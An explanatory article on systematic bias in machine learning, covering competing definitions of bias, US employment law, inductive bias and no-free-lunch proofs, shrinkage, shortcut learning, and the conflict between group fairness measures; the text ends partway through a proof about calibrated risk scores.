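# Systematic Bias in Machine Learning Models: Sources, Measurement and Harm

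## What the word bias means for a learned model

A machine learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules its developers wrote. The developers supply examples, often a great many, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, employers use them to sort job applications, and chatbots run on models trained on text.

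In the widest sense, a model has a systematic bias when its outputs depart from some standard in a consistent direction. A model is biased if its predictions are consistently too low for the same kind of person, but only inaccurate if they are too high as often as too low. Whether a bias is a problem depends on the standard. Statisticians, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers use the word for departures from different standards, so two people can agree on every number a model produces and still disagree about whether it is biased.

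### One model, four standards

A firm might train a model to screen job applicants, using records of people it hired in the past. The model's features are the information about each person, such as qualifications and years of experience. The label is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, in this case whether a supervisor rated the person satisfactory after a year. The model gives each new applicant a score from 0 to 100, meant as a percentage chance of success, and the firm interviews everyone who scores above 50.

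Suppose that 400 men and 100 women apply, all with identical qualifications on paper, and that 240 of the men (60 percent) and 40 of the women (40 percent) would succeed if hired. The firm has two versions of the model. Version A uses sex as a feature and gives every man a score of 60 and every woman a score of 40. Version B has no information about sex, so it gives everyone the overall rate of 280 in 500, or 56.

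| Standard | Version A (uses sex) | Version B (does not) |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate of each group | No departure | 4 points too low for men, 16 too high for women |
| Equal treatment of identical applications | Departs: 60 against 40 | No departure |
| US employment law | Departs: explicit use of a protected trait | No departure |
| Women's share of the population, about half | Departs: no women interviewed | Departs: one interviewee in five is a woman |

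Version A's forecast is correct for each group, but it rejects every woman. Version B treats similar applications alike, but its forecast is wrong for both groups. Danks and London (2017) describe the same forced choice in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, where a developer departs either from a legal standard by using a forbidden but informative variable or from a statistical standard by leaving it out.

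The population standard is the easiest to check but the hardest to interpret. In the figures that Danks and London cite, women made up 7.8 percent of aerospace engineers and 97 percent of speech and language pathologists. Both figures are far from women's share of the population, which is a reason to look for wrongdoing but not proof of it. Danks and London add that the reason is stronger for aerospace engineering, because these professions have a history of discrimination against women and none against men.

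*Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias* (Edenberg and Wood, 2023) describes two tests in US employment law. Disparate treatment covers an algorithm that explicitly considers a protected attribute such as race or sex, and disparate impact covers a disproportionate effect on a protected group without a business justification. Version A fails the first test. Version B passes both because it sends men and women to interview at the same rate. Now suppose the applications differ only in that the women have more gaps in employment, and a third version of the model lowers scores for gaps. Identical applications still get identical scores, so equal treatment holds, but fewer women get interviews. Whether the firm has broken the law depends on whether it can show that gaps are relevant to the job.

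Courts are beginning to hear cases about real systems of this kind. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the software company Workday must answer claims that its product screened out job applicants at other companies. The court allowed the case to proceed but did not find that the software discriminates.

The legal standard is in dispute. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US executive branch on the law, concluded on June 9 that the disparate-impact provisions of federal employment law are unconstitutional as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) interprets and applies them. Former EEOC leaders replied that many years of Supreme Court decisions allow the disparate-treatment and disparate-impact provisions to operate without conflict, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old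 Guidance*. The EEOC also plans to rescind its guidelines on how an employer can show that a selection test with an uneven effect is job-related, with final action projected for November 2026, according to the National Law Review. Employers would still be liable for disparate impact without the guidelines, according to Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026). But if the Office of Legal Counsel's view prevailed, a screening model could stop being biased in the legal sense without any change to its code.

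### Estimators, learners and people

In statistics, the bias of an estimator is its average value over many samples minus the true value, written E[θ̂] − θ, where θ̂ is the estimate and θ is the true value. Some bias of this kind is often worth having. Suppose new hires at one branch of a firm have a true success rate of 50 percent, but the firm has only four past hires there to judge from. The raw rate among the four is unbiased because it averages 50 percent over many such samples, but its typical error in any single sample is 25 points. The midpoint between the raw rate and the company-wide rate of 60 percent averages 55 percent, so it has a bias of 5 points, but its standard deviation is only 12.5 points. Its mean squared error, which is the square of the bias plus the variance, is 25 + 156.25. The square root of that is about 13.5 points, roughly half the error of the unbiased estimate.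 Danks and London give this trade-off, which helps most with small samples, as a good reason to build a statistical bias into a system on purpose.

Estimator bias is seriously flawed as a measure of fairness because, as Edenberg and Wood point out, it takes the data as given. If supervisors rate women unfairly low, a model can match those ratings perfectly and have no estimator bias.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning procedure choose one generalisation over others that fit the training data equally well. Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner without it could not generalise at all. If every successful hire in a firm's records had both a degree and a recommendation from an employee, and every unsuccessful one had neither, the records don't show which of the two matters. The score for an applicant with only one of them will depend on the learner's inductive bias. Johnson (2024),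 in *Varieties of Bias*, gives an example from human vision. A shaded disc on a page could be a bump, a dent or a flat patch of ink, but people see a bump or a dent, depending on the shading, because the visual system assumes that light comes from above. The opposite assumption would work better for a deep-sea animal that gets its light from vents below.

Psychologists call a systematic error in human judgement a cognitive bias. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky traced many such errors to mental shortcuts, such as judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. Gerd Gigerenzer countered that these shortcuts are adaptive and often do as well as slower methods. A model can learn cognitive biases from the human judgements it is trained on. For example, a model that learns to predict supervisors' ratings also learns the errors in those ratings.

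When the public calls a model biased, they usually mean that it is unfair, that is, that it has a systematic tendency that wrongs or unjustly disadvantages some people. A model can be biased in any of the technical senses without being unfair. Philosophers have competing theories of what makes a disadvantage wrongful, and calling a model "biased" does not specify which theory is meant.

### Deviation, unfairness and norms

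Danks and London define bias as deviation from a standard, so there are as many kinds of bias as there are kinds of standard. Their example is a self-driving car whose training data come only from Pittsburgh. The car may be unbiased by the standard of Pittsburgh traffic, but it is biased by the standard of traffic across the United States, where its makers mean to sell it. They also describe using bias as a remedy. A model that allocates health care will influence the future population, so its developers might train it on data that reflect the distribution they want instead of the one that exists. They would be accepting a statistical bias in order to avoid a moral one. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, later narrowed the definition to *systematic* deviation, which excludes random error.

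Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had defined bias much more narrowly in 1996, counting a computer system as biased only if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly. A glitch that scrambles one woman's application is unfair to her, but it doesn't count as bias because it isn't systematic. Nor does a model count as biased for always rejecting applicants who lack a licence the job legally requires, because that isn't unfair. They sorted bias by origin: preexisting bias comes from social institutions, technical bias from design constraints, and emergent bias from the setting in which people use the system.

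Each definition has a drawback. Nobody can establish that a system is biased in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense without first winning a moral argument. Under Danks and London's definition, almost every system is biased by some standard, so calling a system biased means little until the speaker names the standard.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly tries to account for both the pejorative and non-pejorative uses of the word in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022). He argues that a bias is typically a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. In the pejorative sense, the norm is a genuine one, such as a judge's duty of impartiality, so calling a judge biased is a criticism. In the non-pejorative sense, the departure is from a mere standard, such as the behaviour of a fair coin, so calling a bent coin biased is not a criticism. Antony (2022), who holds that the word is fundamentally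 neutral, also sees nothing inherently wrong with a coin landing more often on one face because it is slightly bent.

Kelly's account explains why people in disputes over screening models often find bias in different places. They accept different norms, and each person looks unbiased by their own norms. Even if they both read the figures correctly, a critic who thinks shortlists should mirror the population will call version B biased against women, while a manager who thinks scores should follow each group's record will call it biased against men.

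A reviewer of Kelly's book tested his account with the example of a basketball referee. When a defender steps sideways into the path of the player with the ball, the rules make it a foul by the defender. This referee always calls the foul on the player with the ball, and does so equally often for both teams. He systematically departs from the rules, so on Kelly's account he is biased. The reviewer's intuition is that he is just incompetent. Kelly had anticipated similar cases, such as a person who consistently mispronounces a word. He answered that he was offering an explication, a more precise concept that may differ from ordinary usage in marginal cases. The reviewer did not think that all such cases were marginal.

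The referee's error favours defenders over attackers, so it hurts a team that relies on driving at the basket more than one that shoots from a distance, even though it doesn't single out either team. Software errors, including those of learned models, can have the same effect. A résumé parser that drops the last line of every document treats all applicants identically, but it does the most harm to those who list their certificates last. Finding out who those applicants are matters more than deciding whether to call the error incompetence or bias.

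In *Comments on Kelly*, Selim Berker (2025) argues that distinguishing pejorative from non-pejorative senses of "bias" does not help Kelly answer either counterexamples or scepticism about the external world, and that there is reason to doubt the word has a non-pejorative sense. Kelly's *In Defense of Bias* (2025) resists the suggestion that every non-evaluative use of the word is a misuse. Statistical practice supports Kelly on that narrow point. Statisticians calculate the sign and size of an estimator's bias and sometimes introduce bias deliberately, and it would be odd to tell them that they have misunderstood their own term. Berker's doubt has more force outside the technical literature, where readers will take "biased" as an accusation whatever the writer intended.

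Johnson defends a different neutral account, which defines a bias by what it does. Evidence usually leaves several conclusions open, and a bias is whatever steers a system to one of them. She imagines a woman, Mary, who applies to three graduate programmes in mathematics. One evaluator rejects her because he believes that women are worse at abstract thought. Another claims to believe in equality but finds her somehow unsuitable. The third is a computer program trained on the careers of past students, and most of the successful ones were men. All three go from "woman" to "unsuitable", but by different routes. Because a model can have this tendency without any belief about women, it is a mistake to look for prejudice inside it or to be reassured by finding none. Kelly objects that many standard cases of bias are not best understood as choices among conclusions the evidence leaves open. For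 instance, an evaluator who ignores Mary's excellent grades already had enough evidence to judge her suitable.

### What engineers commit themselves to

Engineers who call bias neutral are right about estimators and learners, but Edenberg and Wood worry that this usage gives companies an excuse. If bias is any deviation from a standard, no one can ever eliminate it, so a company that would rather not change its product can treat a demand for an unbiased algorithm as impossible to meet. The public, they argue, was asking for an end to racism, sexism and other long-documented prejudice. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports a related criticism, that such an abstract term makes harms look like accidental side effects and takes responsibility away from the people who built the system.

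Danks and London would reply that merely calling a system biased doesn't help anyone fix it, because the accusation leaves out the size and source of the deviation and whether it is objectionable. They also warn that trying to make a system neutral by every standard would remove biases that do good. *Public justification and normatively meaningful bias* argues that calling an algorithm biased, in policy or activism, means making moral demands on others, such as that they correct it or compensate its victims, and that these demands need a justification the public can share.

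These positions conflict less than they seem to. The problem Edenberg and Wood describe comes from switching between senses of "bias", as when a customer complains of unfair bias and the vendor replies with a true statement about inductive bias. Using separate terms prevents this confusion. "Systematic tendency" can mean any consistent direction in a model's outputs, whether or not it is fair, and "unfair bias" can mean a tendency that wrongs people. It is then clear that a vendor who says all models have systematic tendencies has not addressed whether this model treats applicants unjustly.

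### Lost opportunities and demeaning portrayals

Unfair bias causes two main kinds of harm, a distinction Edenberg and Wood take from the scholar Kate Crawford. An allocative harm occurs when a system withholds a resource or opportunity from people because of their group, as when a woman gets a lower credit limit than her husband although they share a financial history. A representational harm occurs when a system reinforces a group's subordination through the way it portrays the group. Examples include stereotypes, insults, and the habit of writing "athlete" for men but "female athlete" for women, which treats men as the norm.

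A model can cause representational harm without making a decision about anyone. Birhane recounts that in 2015 Google's photo application labelled Black people as "gorillas", and the label itself was the harm. Erasure is a less visible form of representational harm. Developers often clean training text by deleting documents that contain words on a blocklist, which removes a disproportionate amount of text by and about minorities, including discussion of sexual health in LGBTQI+ communities.

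Crawford argues that most technical work on fairness deals with allocative harm because jobs and loans are discrete and easy to count. Representational harm is diffuse and slow, and rejection rates don't measure it. One system can also cause both. If a chatbot that summarises applications for a recruiter describes equally qualified men as "driven" and women as "supportive", a woman may lose an interview because of that description.

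### How training produces a tendency

Tendencies can enter a model well before anyone runs it, starting with the choice of label. Fazelpour and Danks describe a university that wants to predict "student success". Success is vague, so someone has to pick an outcome that the records contain. If they pick first-year grades, and minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, the model will rank those students lower than a model built on second-year grades would. The effect on the students depends on how the university uses the scores, since low scores could keep them out if used for admissions or bring them extra help if used for tutoring.

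Missing labels can also follow a pattern. The university has no grades for applicants it turned away, and the hiring firm has no ratings for people it never hired, so past decisions determine which outcomes the model can learn from. An accurate label can still record an injustice. If racism at the university holds some students back, a model will correctly learn that they are less likely to succeed there. Version A's forecasts were right, but the gap between 60 and 40 percent might likewise have come from how the firm treats women after hiring them.

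A proxy is a variable that stands in for another. US zip codes correlate with race, so a developer who deletes race from the features but keeps the zip code leaves much of the information about race in the data. Version B was idealised, since real applications are full of hints about sex. Johnson adds a fourth evaluator to Mary's story, who looks only at standardised test scores and avoids learning any applicant's gender. She argues that this method can still amount to a gender bias if women score lower because of unequal access to test preparation. Danks and London ask whether a model may use gender as a proxy for a correlated trait that predicts job performance, when nobody objects to using the trait but nobody can measure it. They leave the question open.

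Labels can be proxies too. A hospital that wants to predict medical need may train its model on medical spending because the records contain spending data, but spending understates the need of patients who do not get the care they need.

Language models, the kind behind chatbots, are trained in two stages. In pretraining, developers have the model predict each next fragment of a word in a very large collection of text, adjusting its internal numbers to reduce the error. Nobody has to write labels, because the text itself contains the correct answers. The model can learn any pattern that helps it predict, including which occupations writers tend to give to women. The result is a base model, which continues a text but is not yet a dependable assistant. To make it one, developers train it further in a second stage, post-training, using example answers, judgements by people or other models about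 which of two answers is better, and rewards for completing tasks. The people who write the examples and judge the answers bring their own tastes and errors, so a tendency in the finished assistant may come from the original text or from post-training, and it is not possible to tell which from the assistant's answers alone.

Calling a model biased makes two claims. The first is that the model has a systematic tendency, as when version A scores identical applications twenty points apart every time. This is a factual claim, and establishing it takes enough comparisons to rule out chance. The second is that the tendency is a fault by some standard. Supporting this claim takes an argument about what the model is for and what its users owe to the people it scores, which more comparisons would not supply.

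## Proofs that learning requires preferences

Mitchell's argument that a learner without inductive bias cannot generalise requires only counting. Suppose the hiring firm records three yes/no features of each applicant: a degree, a recommendation from an employee, and previous experience in the job. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of applicant. Suppose also that applicants of the same kind either all succeed or all fail. A labeling assigns success or failure to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible labelings, and the firm wants to find the true one.

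Each time the firm sees the outcome for a new kind of applicant, it can discard half of the remaining labelings. After seven kinds, two labelings are left. Suppose the firm has seen every kind except people with a degree and a recommendation but no experience, and that all seven outcomes fit the rule "people with at least two of the three succeed". The same outcomes also fit the rule "people with experience and at least one of the other two succeed". The two rules disagree only about the eighth kind, so the firm can't choose between them from its records alone.

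Voting among the surviving labelings doesn't help. After the learner has seen four kinds, 16 labelings remain, and each unseen kind is labeled a success in eight of them and a failure in the other eight. A learner that weights them equally will tie on every unseen kind, so it can only repeat outcomes it has stored. To predict anything else, it needs a preference for some labelings over others, or inductive bias.

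Buntine (1990), in *Myths and Legends in Learning Classification Rules*, credits Mitchell with the first clear statement of this problem in machine learning. He also quotes Paul Utgoff's broad definition of bias, which includes every factor that influences which hypothesis a learner selects, even the set of hypotheses it can consider. By that definition, the firm's choice of features is already a bias. If the firm never records experience, the model has to treat applicants who differ only in experience the same way.

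### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems extend the argument to every learner and every problem. Cullen Schaffer and David Wolpert proved in the 1990s that, averaged over all yes/no problems, every learner gets exactly 50 percent of unseen examples right. The proof is again by counting, since exactly half of the labelings that fit the training data agree with whatever a learner predicts for an unseen input. Using the training data more cleverly can't change this, because those labelings are identical on the training data. So a learner with 90 percent accuracy on some problems must score below 50 percent on others.

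*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example of an unknown function whose inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18. The learner sees that the function maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves, and must predict its output for 0. Most people would guess 0, but the function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with arithmetic that wraps round at 19, fits the three observations equally well and gives 9. There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit the observations, and exactly 19¹⁵ of them give each of the 19 possible answers.

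The 50 percent result assumes that all target functions, the possible true rules connecting inputs to labels, are equally likely. This is a strong assumption because it means that past examples carry no information about future ones. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David proved a version that doesn't need it. They showed that for every learner there is some problem on which it will probably do badly although another learner does perfectly. Their result is harder to dismiss because it assumes less, but it is also less alarming because it leaves open whether anyone will ever meet such a problem.

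Neither version contradicts the mathematical guarantees that textbooks give for standard learning methods. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that those guarantees hold relative to a restricted set of candidate rules. If the set is small enough, a rule chosen from it will perform about as well on new data as it did in training, but the guarantees don't establish that the set contains a good rule.

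### The reply that real data are simple

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that real problems are nothing like random draws from all possible problems. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed language, that outputs the data. A very short program can output a million alternating zeros and ones, but almost all strings can barely be compressed. At most one in about 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. If all labelings were equally likely, the labels in nearly every dataset would be incompressible. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets and saved a great deal of space on most of them, even after counting the size of the network. For those datasets, this rules out with very high confidence the assumption that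 all labelings are equally likely.

Networks must also favour simple rules for this to help them. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and fed them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still provably generalised, although the tables had no spatial structure.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested this more directly in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). They used seven yes/no features, which make 128 possible inputs, and trained on 64 of them. About 2 × 10¹⁹ labelings of the 128 inputs fit any such training set. A learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. A neural network trained on the same examples did far better when the true rule was simple. They then weakened the network's preference for simple rules by widening the spread of its starting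 parameters. The altered network still fitted the training data perfectly but made many more errors on simple targets. Both networks did poorly on very complex targets.

The preference for simple rules has to be extremely strong to work. There are about 2ᴷ rules with a complexity of K bits, so complex rules far outnumber simple ones. In the standard network, the chance that random parameters produce a particular rule falls roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, which cancels the growth in the number of rules. The weakened network still gave the simplest rules about 10²⁵ times the average probability, but this was not enough.

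Mingard and colleagues could predict the complexity of the rules that trained networks found from only two quantities, the preference before training and how well rules of each complexity fit the data. This makes it less likely, at least in this small system, that changing the starting parameters altered the results through something besides simplicity. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, they reported similar patterns on two standard image collections. They also cautioned that large language models probably owe much of their success to inductive biases other than simplicity.

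### The argument from universal induction

The reply from simple data assumes that the *next* problem will be simple too. Inferring this from past problems is itself a generalisation from examples. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the same counting argument applies here. If each past problem is a training example and the next problem is an unseen input, then every possible next problem is consistent with the record. They add that evolution does not avoid this result. Suppose every possible rule of behaviour is equally common in a population of creatures, and only those that respond correctly survive each day. After three days the survivors have a perfect record, but on the fourth day they do no better than chance.

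So a learner must have some preference before it has any experience. Ebtekar and colleagues defend one that builds on Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. His ideal learner uses every possible computer program as a predictor. Each program starts with a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and the learner then shifts weight towards the programs that predict well. Its total loss, which measures in bits how badly it predicted, exceeds that of any program by at most the logarithm of 1 divided by that program's starting weight. For a 100-bit program, the difference is at most about 100 bits, however much data there is.

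A program's length depends on the language, however. Three words are enough to specify the text of *Hamlet* to someone who has a copy, but anyone else needs the whole play. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore let the programs consult all the information the learner already has, so the preference is for whatever is *accessible* from the learner's position. They prove that a rival can do substantially better only if its code already contains information about the data that the learner lacks. For example, a program containing next year's sports results would do better, but nobody has the information needed to write it.

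This is probably the best available answer to where a first preference could come from, but no computer can run the ideal learner, and the theorem guarantees only that no realistic alternative will be much better, not that the learner's predictions will be accurate. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that the simplicity preference of neural networks is a substantive assumption about which models are good, not a general principle of method, and that the choice of language is part of the bias. Buntine made a similar complaint in 1990, comparing a badly chosen preference for simple rules to a drunk who looks for his lost keys under a lamp post because the light is better there. A search among simple rules succeeds only if one of them is close to the truth.

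The theorem also doesn't settle how the firm should treat its eighth kind of applicant. Both remaining rules are short, so a general preference for short rules gives little reason to choose one over the other. The firm needs to either judge whether experience is essential to the job or hire someone without it and see the outcome.

### Squared bias plus variance

Statisticians can put a figure on what a preference saves and what it costs. Let θ be the true value, θ̂ the estimate, and m the estimate's average over many samples. The error in one sample splits into two parts:

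θ̂ − θ = (θ̂ − m) + (m − θ)

Squaring both sides gives

(θ̂ − θ)² = (θ̂ − m)² + 2(θ̂ − m)(m − θ) + (m − θ)²

Averaging over many samples turns the first term into the variance. The middle term disappears, because θ̂ − m averages to zero and m − θ is a fixed number. The last term is the square of the bias. So mean squared error equals squared bias plus variance, the formula behind the earlier example of a branch with four past hires.

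Halving an unbiased estimate with a variance of 4 divides the variance by four, to 1, but the estimate now averages half the true value, so it is biased. If the true value is 2, the bias is −1 and the mean squared error (squared bias plus variance) is 1 + 1 = 2, down from 4. If the true value is 10, the bias is −5 and the error is 25 + 1 = 26. Halving helps whenever the true value is within about 3.5 of zero and hurts outside that range. The statistician doesn't know the true value, so this calculation can't tell her whether to halve. She has to assume that values near zero are likely, and if that assumption is false, she would do better without it.

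Statisticians call this kind of pull towards a chosen point shrinkage. With three or more quantities to estimate, a suitable version lowers the total expected error whatever the true values are, as Willard James and Charles Stein showed in 1961. Efron and Morris (1975) give the rule for raw estimates with normally distributed errors and a variance of 1. Each estimate becomes

μ + (1 − (k − 2)/S)(x − μ)

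where x is the raw estimate, μ an initial guess at its true value, k the number of quantities, and S the sum of the squared distances between the raw estimates and the guesses. If the raw estimates lie far from the guesses, S is large and the rule hardly moves them. The raw estimates have a total expected error of k. The shrunken ones always have less, and if every guess is exactly right their total is only 2.

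Efron and Morris used this kind of shrinkage to predict 18 baseball players' batting averages for the rest of the 1970 season from their first 45 times at bat. The squared error was less than half that of the raw averages. However, the guarantee covers the total error, not the error for each player. *Stein's paradox and batting averages* (2018) quotes a later remark by Efron and Trevor Hastie that shrinkage improves overall performance "at a possible danger to individual estimates". The danger is greatest for players like Roberto Clemente, the top batter in the group, because the method treats part of an outstanding record as luck.

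### Small groups that differ

The same thing can happen to groups of people. Suppose a lender estimates repayment rates for 20 groups of equal size. Seven groups truly repay at 2 percentage points above the overall average, twelve at 2 points below it, and one at 10 points above it. Each raw estimate has a variance of 4, so the total expected squared error is 80. If the lender moves every estimate halfway to the overall average, the error falls from 4 to 2 for nineteen groups and rises from 4 to 26 for the last one, which brings the total to 64. This is an improvement by the lender's measure, but the group with the best record now looks, on average, only half as far above the others as it really is, so its members may pay more for their loans.

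A group that repaid at 10 points below average would get an error of the same size in its favour. Shrinkage therefore doesn't inherently work against minorities, but it tends to affect them more. The less data a lender has on a group, the noisier the raw rate and the stronger the statistical case for pulling it towards everyone else's. Members of small groups are therefore judged more by other people's behaviour than members of large groups. Collecting more data helps, since four times as many records would cut the variance from 4 to 1 and let the lender shrink much less. Until then, somebody has to decide whether a lower total error justifies a large error for one group, because that can't be settled by the formula for mean squared error. This question is related to the trade-offs between groups' error rates.

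### How a preference for simple rules produces shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when circumstances change. For example, a network that learns to tell water birds from land birds may rely on whether the background contains water, and it will then misclassify a duck on a lawn. Shortcuts are often simpler than the rule people intended the network to learn, so the preference for simplicity that lets networks generalise also leads them to use shortcuts.

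Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed this with pairs of pictures stacked one above the other. In one class, a handwritten 0 sat above a photograph of a car. In the other, a handwritten 1 sat above a truck. A network could classify the images by the digit, by the vehicle or by both. The researchers trained four well-known types of network, and all of them reached 100 percent accuracy. They then shuffled either the digits or the vehicles across the images. Shuffling the vehicles did not change the networks' answers, while shuffling the digits reduced the networks to guessing. The vehicles could also be learned, since one of the four types reached 95.4 percent accuracy when it had only the vehicles to go on.

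This is another case of Mitchell's problem. The training images never showed a zero above a truck, so the digit rule and the vehicle rule fitted almost equally well, and the networks' inductive bias decided between them. In another experiment, however, this bias led networks to use a rule that fitted the data less well. Shah and colleagues built artificial data with one simple cue that was right 95 percent of the time and several complex cues that were always right. The networks relied entirely on the simple cue and got about 5 percent of new examples wrong, although they made no errors when trained on the complex cues alone. Neither averaging several networks nor training them on deliberately altered inputs solved the problem.

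Shah and colleagues designed their data to separate the cues cleanly, which real data seldom do. But *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports the same behavior with images where fine texture matters most. Networks learned from a few coarse patterns even though the many fine ones predicted better. In hiring, the simple cue might be a gap in employment, while better evidence of skill is spread across a long work history.

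### Where research on shortcuts stands

According to *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), researchers now think a network's use of a cue depends on both how reliably the cue predicts the label and how easily the network can extract it from the input, rather than on simplicity alone.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn this into a calculation. They treat a learner as looking for the shortest description of its training labels. A rule's total length is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, plus the extra bits needed on each example because its predictions are imperfect. Say a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.5 extra bits per example, while a better rule takes 1,000 bits and needs 0.05. The shortcut has the shorter total with 1,000 examples (600 bits against 1,050), but the better rule does with 4,000 (1,200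 bits against 2,100). The totals are equal at 2,000 examples, and beyond that the learner prefers the better rule.

They tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell low digits from high ones and colour served as the shortcut. Networks relied on colour when they had few examples and switched to the digit's shape when they had more. Across the experiments, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. More data did not always help. When the images also carried hidden watermarks, which were hard to learn but highly predictive, networks with enough data switched from shape to the watermarks, which would be useless on images from a new source. The theory assumes that rival rules use entirely separate cues, so its predictions may be less accurate on messier data.

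Later work has corrected a famous example of a shortcut. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that image networks recognise objects mainly by texture, whereas people go by shape. They used pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, such as an aeroplane with the texture of a clock. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, objected that the texture filled the whole picture, including the background, which gave it an unfair advantage. They instead removed one kind of cue at a time. A standard network kept 80 percent of its accuracy when they suppressed texture but only 28 percent when they scrambled local shape (the form of an object's parts). With local shape scrambled, people kept 76 percent and a network with the same architecture but a newer training method kept 62 percent, so much of the standard network's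 weakness came from its training.

Engineers can also change the preference. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, searched for alternatives to the activation function, the small formula that each unit of a network applies to its input. For image tasks, the best formulas they found were nearly identical to the standard ones. For tables of data and tasks with shortcuts, they found better formulas, which favoured more complex rules. The result for tables is compatible with the finding by Goldblum and colleagues that image networks generalise on tables, because a preference can be good enough for learning without being the best one. It matters for decisions about people because lenders and employers keep most of their records in tables.

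Most other remedies change the training data or the training objective. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) lists several from computer vision, including masking image backgrounds and training on pictures edited by an image generator to remove the shortcut. It notes that research on shortcuts has only recently reached robotics. Another method on the list minimises the error on the group of examples where the network does worst, instead of the average error, which would penalise a network more for misjudging the ducks on lawns. But developers must first mark which training examples each shortcut affects, so the method works only against shortcuts they already know about.

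## Proofs that fairness measures conflict

When the lender moved every group's estimate towards the average, the total error fell but one group's error grew. Mistakes in yes/no decisions are also split between groups. Suppose the lender uses 100 past borrowers from each of two groups to test a model that flags borrowers likely to default. The base rate, or share of borrowers who defaulted, is 50 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B.

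| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, defaulted | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged, repaid | 10 | 4 |
| Not flagged, defaulted | 10 | 4 |
| Not flagged, repaid | 40 | 76 |

The most common measures of fairness between groups compare fractions from this table:

- The selection rate is the share of the whole group that the model flags. It is 50 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B.
- The false negative rate is the share of defaulters that the model misses. It is 10 in 50 for group A and 4 in 20 for group B, so 20 percent in both.
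- Precision is the share of flagged borrowers who default. It is 40 in 50 and 16 in 20, so 80 percent in both.
- The false positive rate is the share of repaying borrowers that the model wrongly flags. It is 10 in 50, or 20 percent, in group A, but 4 in 80, or 5 percent, in group B.

The same share of flagged borrowers default in both groups, and the model catches the same share of defaulters in each. But among borrowers who repay, it is four times as likely to flag someone from group A as someone from group B.

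### Why the false positive rates must differ

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this gap follows from the base rates. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV the precision (short for positive predictive value), and FNR and FPR the false negative and false positive rates. In a group of N people, Np default and the model catches Np(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by N(1 − p), the number of people who repay, gives

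FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. If precision and the false negative rate are the same in both groups, only the first factor can vary, and it depends only on the base rate. So groups with different base rates must have different false positive rates, unless the model produces no false positives or no true positives.

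The lender can still choose which measure to give up. It could keep precision at 80 percent and lower group A's false positive rate to 5 percent, but the model would then miss 40 of the group's 50 defaulters. Or it could raise group B's false positive rate to 20 percent by wrongly flagging 16 reliable borrowers instead of 4. Both error rates would then be equal across the groups, but precision in group B would fall to 50 percent, so only half of its flagged borrowers would default, compared with 80 percent in group A. Chouldechova thinks that giving up equal precision may sometimes be the best option. One way to do this is to use a different cutoff for each group, which again raises the legal problem of treating people differently by a protected trait.

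Many models give scores instead of flags. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the outcome occurs in every group, so that about 30 percent of the people who score 30 percent have the outcome. Calibration doesn't guarantee equal precision. If the lender flags everyone who scores above 50 percent, and the flagged borrowers all score 90 percent in group A and 60 percent in group B, then precision is about 90 percent in group A and 60 percent in group B, even though the scores are calibrated in both.

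### The theorem for scores

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. It considers three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome get the same average score in one group as in the other, and the same is true of people who don't have the outcome. The last two conditions extend equal false negative and false positive rates to scores. All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the available features allow perfect prediction.

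The core of the proof is short. Ten people with a calibrated score of 30 percent have scores that add up to 3, and about three of them will have the outcome. So the scores in a whole group add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome. Let x be the average score of borrowers who repay and y the average score of those who default, with both the same in each group. Then

Group A: 50x + 50y = 50

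Group B: 80x + 20y = 20

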